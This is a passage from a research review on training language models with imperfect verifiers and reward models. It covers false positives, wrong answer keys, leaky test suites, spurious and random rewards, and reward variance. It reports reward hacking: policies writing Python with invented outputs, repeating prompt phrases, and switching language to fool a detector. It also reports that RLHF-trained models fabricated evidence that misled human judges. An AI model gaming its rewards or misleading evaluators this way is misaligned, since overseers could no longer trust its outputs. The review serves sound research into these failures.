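Egashira and colleagues tested this by adding known errors to a perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated new questions throughout training, so the models could not memorize answers, and the true reward was always available for comparison. Training ran for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups in which every rollout has the same reward. Each step used 64 questions with four rollouts each.

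The experiments compared random errors with several systematic ones. Some verifiers rejected correct answers that contained the LaTeX mark for opening a displayed formula, and others rejected correct answers that lacked it. Still others accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the truth, or any response that contained a chosen word. The table gives the share of 500 new questions that each policy answered correctly in a single attempt.

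| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers with the formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers without the formula mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
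| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues describe three departures from ideal training. In a *delay*, the true reward stays below that of the clean run but ends near it. In a *plateau*, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a *collapse*, it falls. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points short of its clean result when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers at random. Systematic false positives caused the plateaus and collapses.

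False negatives did little harm because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so almost no response earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic. But a policy cannot avoid every false negative. If a verifier rejects all answers in some subject, the policy has nothing to learn from in that subject. Natural false negatives can also cause a lasting loss of accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a policy reached 51.82% accuracy with an overly strict rule-based checker and 54.46% after the researchers fixed the checker's false negatives.

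The plateaus happened because almost every rollout came to get the same reward, which left the policy with almost nothing to learn from. When the verifier accepted answers close to the true value, its false positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning nearly stopped. The policy kept the ability it had gained by that point. After training with the "Certainly" verifier, Qwen solved only 64.3% of questions at the first attempt but 90.0% within sixteen attempts, compared with 91.0% within sixteen attempts after clean training.

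Collapse caused a much larger loss. With the "python" verifier, Qwen solved only 4.0% of questions within sixteen attempts, down from 86.2% before training. The policy had mostly replaced its usual responses instead of just adding a word to them. It wrote Python code for the sum and made up an output, since it had no way to run the code. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054, while the true answer is 79.637. Every response of this kind earned full reward, and the step-by-step working that might have produced a right answer became rare.

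### When a rewarded habit destroys performance

Both words earned a reward every time, so the difference between a plateau and a collapse must come from what the policy does when it uses them. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the *conditional advantage* of a trigger t. They take all responses that contain the trigger, S_t, and average the advantages A* that a perfect verifier would have given them:

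$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

The value is positive when responses with the trigger are right more often than the policy's other responses, and negative when they are right less often.

The team then looked for three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15% of OLMo's responses before training. They found 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and 119 with a negative one. They did a separate training run for each of the 30 phrases and for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119, using that phrase as the trigger. The table shows the pattern for four of the phrases. Its last column is the true reward at the end of training, and its product column is conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency.

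| Phrase that earns a reward | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Product | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 0.02 |

Phrases that appeared with good work led to plateaus, whether common or fairly rare. The common phrase "reason step by", which appeared with bad work, led to collapse. It comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering it. A rarer phrase that appeared with bad work did almost no harm. Egashira and colleagues explain that correct answers, which did not contain the phrase, became more common, so the phrase became rarer.

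Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as the loss following conditional advantage times initial frequency, but this product does not put the four runs in order. As it rises from −0.017 to +0.033, the final reward rises from 0.02 to 0.89 and then falls to 0.68. The two factors do predict the outcome when considered together without multiplying them. The sign of the conditional advantage separates plateaus from collapses, and the frequency seems to determine whether a harmful behavior spreads before the policy learns to do the task properly.

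The "reason step by" run also conflicts most clearly with the claim that any positive J is enough. Even if every response containing the phrase was wrong, the verifier accepted only about 15% of wrong answers before training, which gives a J of about 0.85. OLMo reached 87.4% with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random and had a J of only 0.5.

Lowering the false positive rate can even produce a worse policy. In another experiment, Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance of the verifier that accepted answers near the true value, so that it accepted errors only above that value or only below it. This verifier made fewer mistakes at the start but produced worse policies, especially with OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided tolerance taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

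Whether a policy exploits an error also depends on what it already tends to write. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never used the word "python" on this task, and the "python" verifier trained it about as well as a perfect one. Some errors are hard to trigger. When the verifier accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain interval, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the error only slowed learning. The exception was an interval near the length that responses reach under clean training, so responses could fall within it without the policy learning to target it.

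The damage also depends on how consistently the reward makes the error. When "python" earned a reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% it came close to clean training. This is probably because a policy with good arithmetic is right about 90% of the time, so solving the problems eventually earns more reward than using "python". If "python" always earns the reward, solving the problems can at best earn the same amount.

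These patterns held across three repeated runs, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. The main limitation is that the researchers chose the errors themselves, and most of the triggers were simple words or phrases that worked on every question. Real verifiers can make many different errors at once, and some may apply to only one question.

### The model's own mistakes as the answer key

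A wrong answer key creates systematic errors. On an affected question, the checker rejects the right answer and accepts one particular wrong one. If the wrong label comes from the model's own mistakes, the policy already gives that answer fairly often, so it will soon be rewarded for it.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They started from an existing dataset in which every label was supposed to be a wrong answer by that model. Earlier researchers had trained on it and come within 5% of the accuracy they got from correct labels. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the labels and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the software had failed to match two forms of the same answer. They removed 16.4% of the data using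 GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker, a GPT-5 judge and inspection by hand, which left 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

Training on these labels left the model 9.0 points below the clean run on MATH-500. On two sets of mathematics competition problems, AIME and AMC, it was 10.0 and 8.5 points below. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With a mix of wrong and correct labels, accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose. According to Gupta and Joshi, the average drop in accuracy over five benchmarks grew from 1.5 points at 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points at 100%. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe.

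Zhu and Kang also found that the average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong labels than with correct ones, because the wrong labels matched answers the model already tended to give. The model's responses became shorter and less varied. When allowed several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model, which suggests that it had lost some of its alternative approaches. They call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for its existing mistakes and so does little to push it towards other answers.

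Errors in a real dataset had a similar effect. BIRD is a collection of questions that a model must translate into SQL, the language for querying databases. Zhu and Kang examined 600 of its training examples and corrected 372 (62%). Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate when trained on the original examples than when trained on the corrected ones. People had made these errors, so the harm does not depend on the wrong answers coming from the model itself.

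In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They replaced a chosen share of correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer, normally using 2,048 training problems. In most settings, results with up to 30% wrong labels stayed close to those from training on correct labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% wrong labels. Llama models got worse at 50%, as did a Qwen model on puzzles about graphs and grids, which are rare in the text models learn from.

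The type of error doesn't explain the disagreement, since both teams used the model's own wrong answers. If anything, the labels Rahman and colleagues chose should be easier to learn, because they used the most frequent mistake, which the policy is most likely to produce again. Other differences between the two designs matter more.

Zhu and Kang measure how far a model falls short of the clean run, while Rahman and colleagues ask whether most of the improvement remains. One of Rahman and colleagues' Qwen models gained about 30 points on MATH-500 with correct labels. Losing several points of that gain would count as damage by Zhu and Kang's standard but as robustness by Rahman and colleagues' standard.

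The two studies also generated answers differently. Zhu and Kang always took the model's most likely next piece of text. Rahman and colleagues sampled at temperature 1, which uses the model's probabilities unaltered, and averaged over 16 answers. An untrained model does badly at temperature 1, so any training that shifts probability toward its most likely outputs will raise its score. Lowering the temperature causes a similar shift, and in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic task, lowering it from 1 to 0.6 raised untrained Qwen's score from 20.6% to 53.3%. Training on wrong labels also shifts probability this way, so it could produce part of the gain that Rahman and colleagues measured.

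The choice of problems may have helped too. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between one and fifteen times in sixteen attempts, so the policy could find the right answer to every problem that still had a correct label. With 70% wrong labels, about 600 problems still had correct ones, far more than Qwen needed. In a separate experiment with correct labels, training on eight problems improved it almost as much as training on 2,048. Rahman and colleagues also restrained the policy with a KL penalty, which Zhu and Kang's training formula lacks. Finally, some of the replacement labels may have been right. In the dataset that Zhu and Kang cleaned, 16.4% were, and at that rate a nominal 70% of wrong labels would really be about 59%.

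J offers a rough check on these results. On a question with a wrong label, the checker accepts no right answers and some share b of the wrong ones, so J is −b. On a question with a correct label, J is 1. If a share γ of the questions have wrong labels, the average is

$$\bar{J} = (1-\gamma) - \gamma b$$

which is positive as long as γ is below 1/(1 + b). If a third of the model's wrong answers match the false label, for example, the limit is 75%. That fits Qwen's results in mathematics but not Llama's losses at 50%. It also fails when every label is wrong. J is then negative on every question and the equation predicts decline, yet Zhu and Kang's model still beat the untrained one on first attempts.

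This is probably because they tested it on different problems. A policy that learns to answer 12 to a training question whose correct answer is 15 gains nothing it can use on the next question. It carries over more general habits, such as the answer format and a stronger preference for its first idea. Wrong labels therefore waste training and narrow the policy, but they don't teach it one trick, like "python", that works on every problem.

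### Tests that let wrong programs pass

Errors specific to one problem occur naturally in test suites for code. If the tests for a task miss a bug, they miss it every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured how such errors affect training. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 MBPP problems with either the original tests, about three per problem, or the extended MBPP+ tests, about 105 per problem. Each suite was used in five runs of 400 steps, with GRPO and no KL penalty. Zhang preregistered the main analysis and set 1.5 points as the threshold for an important loss.

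The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the extended tests did, but the policy trained on the original tests was hardly any worse. On 292 other problems, scored with the extended tests, it scored 0.20 points lower than the policy trained on the extended tests, with a 90% interval from 0.74 points lower to 0.42 points higher.

Some of the apparent false positives were good programs that the extended tests had wrongly rejected. Zhang examined all 2,821 cases and judged 47.57% to be truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61%. The policy was therefore rewarded for many programs with real bugs. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the extended tests, so only programs that the extended tests rejected received positive advantage.

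Even so, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests stayed about the same throughout training. It also did not grow in longer, 800-step runs with two other small models, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase. Zhang also sampled programs from the models before training. For nine of the eleven most persistent sources of false positives, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the programs accepted then as among those accepted after training. Zhang concludes that the weak tests mostly rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach them new ones.

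The locations of the errors support this reading. False positives made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on problems where the original tests had let wrong programs from the untrained model pass, and 2.1% on the other problems. A bug that gets past the tests on one task rarely helps on another, so the policy had no general habit to learn. When a wrong program and a right one in the same group both passed, the update favoured neither.

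The result is only partly reassuring. The policies trained on the extended tests improved by just two to three points, so there was little gain for bad rewards to reduce. A loss of 0.74 points, at the edge of the interval, would be a sizeable part of that gain. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and stronger models might exploit the tests in ways these could not.

A rule-based checker can also have a loophole that works on many problems. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi describe a study of logic puzzles in which the policy was supposed to find a general rule, but the checker tested only whether its predicted labels were correct. Some trained models listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule, in one case on up to 74% of the hard puzzles. The training reward and the true reward diverged from about step 250. Gupta and Joshi also report that superficial text can fool AI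 judges into accepting bad answers, and that policies have learned to produce such text during training. The harm depends on whether one habit earns rewards across many prompts, and how often a real scorer's errors follow such a pattern is a separate question.

### Human evaluators

Researchers had the same worry about human feedback before training with automatic checkers became common. A reward model fitted to people's judgments may fail to penalize the errors that people overlook. A policy trained on it could then become better at convincing people without becoming more accurate.

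Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the other task, a coding model wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, which the researchers used to imitate the brief checks people make.

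The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The judges had three minutes for each answer or ten for each program, and they did not know whether it came from a model before or after training. The table shows the share of wrong outputs that the judges accepted, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

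| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of outputs that people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after training, while the share that were correct barely changed. The judges took as much care as before. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both models, and they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. After training, the model that answered reading questions made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the judges' own simple tests. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, which made them more accurate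 and made their wrong outputs mislead people far less often.

A later review casts doubt on how well these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they no longer found evidence for the original claims. In the full review, published on ICLR Blogposts, they say they do not dispute the general point that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The higher false positive rates may therefore show what happens when a policy exploits a badly flawed reward, but they are weak evidence that standard training on human feedback has the same effect.

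## The view that the model's prior knowledge matters more than the reward

The arguments so far trace what a policy learns to the errors in its reward. Another line of research began with *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. J is zero for a random reward, so the equation for random errors predicts no learning. If a model can gain this much from a reward without information, a near-chance scorer may contribute little to the good results of training on it.

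### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset and varied how they assigned the reward. To test incorrect labels, they kept only problems where the untrained model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded responses that gave that answer.

| Reward | Responses that earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Those that match the answer key | 29.1 |
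| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect labels | Those that match a wrong answer the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all responses, by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Those with an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The model eventually gained 15 to 20 points whether 70%, 30% or 0.1% of responses randomly received a reward of 1. It gained nothing when no responses did, because all the responses in each group then had the same reward.

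Other models responded differently. Of the ten the team trained, the Llama and OLMo2 models barely improved or got worse with spurious rewards, and the OLMo2 models made significant gains only with correct labels. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. A smaller mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, improved with random rewards, but more slowly.

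Shao and colleagues looked for a behavior in Qwen2.5-Math-7B that training could amplify, and found one they call code reasoning. In 65% of its answers to MATH-500, the untrained model wrote Python code and made up the output, as Egashira and colleagues' Qwen model learned to do. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Random rewards raised the share with code to 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised the total score to about 59%, roughly half of the 21.4-point gain.

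The team also induced the habit without any training, by making each response begin with a sentence proposing to use Python. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15.0 points and lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6. The same difference explains why rewarding the word "python" improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but destroyed the arithmetic of Egashira and colleagues' models, since code appeared with good work in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses but with bad work in theirs.

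Habits other than code reasoning are also involved. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any response containing "python", the format reward stopped helping, but incorrect labels improved MATH-500 scores as much as before. The researchers suggest that the model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

Part of the gain may come from a starting score that a bad prompt made too low. Recovering from a bad prompt is a real improvement, but the model learns no mathematics by doing so. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same team, describes an irrelevant prompt that raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt, without training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models, so measurements that use it probably underestimate what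 these models could do before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

### Clipping in the training objective

Random rewards give every response an expected advantage of zero, whether it is right or wrong. A good model's rewarded responses are mostly right, but so are its penalized ones, so the rewards don't favor right answers on average. Shao and colleagues therefore looked for a bias in the training algorithm and proposed clipping as its source. Clipping limits how far one round of updates can change the policy's probabilities.

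GRPO applies the limit to each token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. Write ρ for the token's new probability divided by its old one. The token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

to the objective. A positive advantage stops pushing once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, and a negative one stops once ρ falls below 1 − ε.

Suppose the clipping parameter ε is 0.2. A token with a probability of 90% can't reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, but it can reach the lower limit of 72%. Clipping can therefore cancel some updates that lower this token's probability, but none that raise it. A token at 2% can reach both limits, at 2.4% and 1.6%. Over many coin-flip rewards, the likely token should become likelier, and the policy should do more of what it already did most often.

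To test this, Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. One was to switch it off in the code. The other two made only one update per batch of responses, so the old and new probabilities were equal when the trainer compared them. Random rewards produced a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no reliable gain without it. However, runs without clipping varied greatly, and some reached high accuracy by chance. Clipping may make the gain more dependable, but a model can improve without it.

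Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that clipping is too weak to explain the gains. Let C⁺ be the total change that the upper limit makes to one response's contribution to the objective. For small enough steps, they prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\,|C^+| \le c_1\,\eta\sqrt{L} + \min\big(c_2\,\eta\sqrt{p_+}\,L,\ c_3\,\eta^3 L\big)$$

where η is the step size, L is the response's length in tokens and p₊ is the share of tokens that reach the limit. The bound shrinks with the step size. From this and their experiments, they conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards.

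The bound alone does not settle the question. The constants c₁ and c₂ are inversely proportional to the smallest probability the policy gives any token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that probability is at most 1 in 100,000, so each constant includes a factor of at least 100,000. The true effect could be far below the bound, but the proof does not rule out a small bias that adds up over hundreds of updates.

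Chen and colleagues do find that clipping lowers the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over different responses. According to a standard approximation that ignores clipping, one update changes entropy by

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x),\ A(x,y)\big)$$

Entropy falls when likely responses earn more than unlikely ones. Random rewards make the covariance between a response's likelihood and its reward zero, so the formula predicts no change in entropy, but entropy fell in runs with clipping. Lower entropy did not guarantee higher accuracy, though. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later account of these experiments, notes that accuracy could improve while entropy rose or fell. Clipping can thus make a policy's likely responses even more likely, but this raises accuracy only if those responses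 are good.

### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues suggest instead that Qwen's preferences were good because it had already been trained on the test problems. Qwen2.5's training data included a vast number of web pages, some of which may have contained MATH-500 problems and their solutions. A random reward could then help the model recall answers without improving its ability to solve new problems.

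One test gives a model the first part of a question and asks it to write the rest. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.60% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. This is strong evidence that Qwen was trained on the questions, but it does not show that memory caused the gains from random rewards.

To get problems that no model could have memorized, Wu and colleagues wrote RandomCalculation, a program that generates new arithmetic problems. According to Mao and colleagues, correct rewards led to lasting improvement on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards did not. On MATH-500, by contrast, Wu and colleagues had reproduced the gains from random and incorrect rewards with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

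AIME scores offer a weaker comparison. On the 2024 questions, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, against 15.3 for correct rewards. On the 2025 questions, written after the model's training cutoff, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct rewards, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each year has only 30 questions, so 4.5 points is little more than one question.

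Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, searched for signs of recall inside the model. They first measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\text{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid X,\, y_{<t})\Big)$$

As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, its perplexity fell on MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, meaning that it became better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the text around them. For Llama and OLMo, perplexity rose on both. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems that the team considered free of leaks, Qwen's perplexity stayed high on both the answers and the full text.

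They then copied activations from the trained Qwen model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether its accuracy recovered. Copying from the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that researchers often interpret as a store of facts, worked better than copying from the attention heads. Recovery stayed high through layers 18 to 20 and then dropped sharply at layer 21. Yan and colleagues' interpretation is that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a memorized answer and the later layers adapt to that signal. The same procedure recovered very little accuracy in Llama.

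Yan and colleagues' choice of examples weakens this interpretation. They count a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. That group would also include questions the model got right because it adopted a better method or stopped making formatting mistakes. The activations may therefore show where the trained model produces its new answers without showing that those answers come from memory.

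Results on LiveMathBench also show that memory doesn't fully explain Qwen's gains. Qwen improved slightly on it after training with spurious rewards, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues tentatively attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. Contamination probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, and Shao and colleagues have become more cautious in *Spurious Rewards*. Their February 2026 revision says that random rewards can give Qwen models large gains that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

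### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen developers, so they look for an explanation that doesn't depend on leaked test questions. They argue that random rewards do less damage to stronger models because they reinforce fewer mistakes. In a group of eight responses, coin flips reward an average of two wrong answers if four are wrong, but only 0.5 if one is wrong.

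Prior knowledge explains why a strong model might withstand random rewards, but it is a weaker explanation for why one would improve. Random rewards give no expected push towards right answers, however strong the model is, so something else must cause any improvement.

Chen and colleagues recount an objection from Oertell and colleagues, who found in their own experiments that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains others have reported to details of the algorithm and the evaluation.

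In a study from autumn 2026, Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model's strength from that of the quality of its responses. They used two saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and another from shortly after it began *mid-training*, a later stage with more carefully selected data. Each version wrote a set of responses to newly generated arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. The researchers assigned random rewards to the responses and trained both versions on both sets, so within a set, the two versions learned from the same text and rewards. The table summarizes 16 runs for each combination of version and response set.

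| Version that wrote the responses | Version trained on them | Accuracy before | Average gain in points | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that both the model's own state and the responses it learns from matter. The last two rows support this conclusion. The comparison on the earlier version's responses is much weaker evidence, because one of the later version's sixteen runs gained 66.5 points and the other fifteen gained less than half a point on average.

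In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens, kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and trained a slightly later version of OLMo-2 on random rewards. Its accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they removed the instruction too, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Because the policy could not have learned to solve particular problems from random tokens, some runs probably happened to strengthen a general way of responding to mathematical instructions, which then worked on real problems. Mao and colleagues allow that this could be as superficial as producing answers more reliably.

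These gains occurred on synthetic problems, which is evidence that memorized answers don't fully explain them. But the model may still have been trained on many similar problems, since OLMo-2's mid-training data were partly chosen for particular tasks.

### Problems the model rarely solves

A random reward can make a policy commit to the answer it already favors, which can raise average accuracy while eliminating correct answers on hard prompts. Suppose a policy gives the right answer 60% of the time on half of a test's problems. On the harder half, it gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 32.5%. If it always gives its most common answer to each problem, average accuracy rises to 50%, but accuracy on the harder half falls from 5% to zero.

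Committing to its most common answer helps a policy only if that answer is right, which can happen even at a low solve rate. A policy that is right 20% of the time and scatters its other answers widely would benefit, but one that is right 5% of the time and gives a particular plausible wrong answer more often than the right one would not.

Committing to a general method can have a different effect from committing to an answer. If the policy already has a good method that it seldom uses, a lucky run may make that method common and raise accuracy on problems it used to fail. The best evidence comes from Mao and colleagues' standard training runs, in which each version of OLMo-2 learned from its own responses. The version from the end of pretraining initially solved 2.5% of problems. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average, but random rewards raised it by only 4.3. The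 version from early in mid-training initially solved 13.5%, and random rewards raised its accuracy by 26.8 points on average.

The second result is an exception to the idea that random rewards help only where the model is already mostly right. Mao and colleagues measured the starting score by taking the model's most likely token at each step. Making those same tokens more likely would not raise that score, so the successful runs must have changed which tokens were most likely.

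But the improvement was unreliable. Four of the eight runs reached 59.0 to 77.5%, which means the other four gained little or nothing on average. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. This variation may also explain why Qwen showed no gain on RandomCalculation while OLMo-2 sometimes improved on synthetic problems.

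The choice of prompts matters too. Mao and colleagues cite an August 2026 study by Clay and colleagues in which random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when it was trained on math prompts. With prompts from WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, the model improved little on MATH and got worse on AMC.

None of these studies reports gains by how often the model initially solved each prompt. A low average score is only a rough sign that the problems are hard for the model, because it may be due more to poor formatting or an unsuitable method. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH-500 rose from 3.0% to 13.0% when Shao and colleagues changed only how its responses began. Mao and colleagues used grade-school arithmetic problems, which were hard for the model they studied but are not hard for current ones. So there is little evidence that random rewards help a capable model on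 problems that are still hard for it.

The starting solve rate doesn't determine how much a model can learn from good rewards. Mao and colleagues found two versions of OLMo that both started out solving 3.5% of problems. With correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Prior knowledge limits what a model can learn, but an accurate reward can still add a lot when right answers are rare, as the end-of-pretraining model's 79.5-point gain shows.

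If a model improves when trained with a near-chance scorer, the developer can find out how much the scorer contributed by training the same starting model on the same prompts with rewards assigned by coin flip. The comparison needs several runs of each kind, because one lucky run can make a method look successful. It also needs separate results for prompts the model rarely solved at the start. Choosing the best of the random runs would require correct answers, which the developer may not have for the hardest prompts.

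## The view that benchmark accuracy is the wrong measure of a reward model

Training one policy on real scores and another on coin flips shows how much a reward model contributes, but only after both runs are finished. To choose between reward models beforehand, developers usually compare their pairwise accuracy on a benchmark. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that accuracy is an incomplete guide because it depends only on how a reward model orders responses, while the speed of learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If so, a reward model that is often wrong could train a policy faster than one that never errs, even though the benchmark would rank it lower.

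### Reward variance

Take a policy π, a prompt x and a reward model r. The *reward variance* is the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score on that prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \bar r(x)\big)^2\Big] = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The second form uses two responses, y and y′, sampled independently from the policy. Pairwise accuracy depends on the sign of the gap between their scores, and reward variance depends on its size.

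Responses the policy hardly ever writes add almost nothing to the variance, so the same reward model has a different variance for each policy. Doubling every score quadruples the variance, so Razin and colleagues put reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

Their main theorem concerns the time a policy needs to raise its average reward on a prompt by a fixed amount γ. The reward can be the score used in training or the true quality of the responses. Write V for the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. The time is then at least

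$$t_\gamma \;\ge\; C \cdot V^{-1/3}$$

where C depends on γ, the strength of the KL penalty, the maximum length of a response and the network itself. If V falls to a thousandth of its value, the minimum time rises tenfold.

The proof starts from an earlier result that the gradient shrinks along with the reward variance when a model chooses tokens through a softmax, the standard function for turning a network's outputs into probabilities. Razin and colleagues show that the gradient also can't grow quickly once training begins, because low variance shrinks the higher derivatives, which control how fast the gradient changes. The policy therefore takes a long time to leave the nearly flat surface it starts on.

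The theorem shows that low variance guarantees slow learning, but not that high variance guarantees fast learning. It also assumes very small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates each gradient from a few rollouts.

### How an accurate reward model can be slow

Suppose, for example, that a policy gives four responses to a prompt, each a quarter of the time, and two reward models score them on the same scale from 0 to 1. Model A ranks all four correctly, but it gives its highest and lowest scores only to responses that this policy never writes. Model B puts two of the six pairs in the wrong order.

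| Response | True quality | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.2 |
| Third | 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.4 |
| Pairwise accuracy | | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | | 0.0005 | 0.065 |

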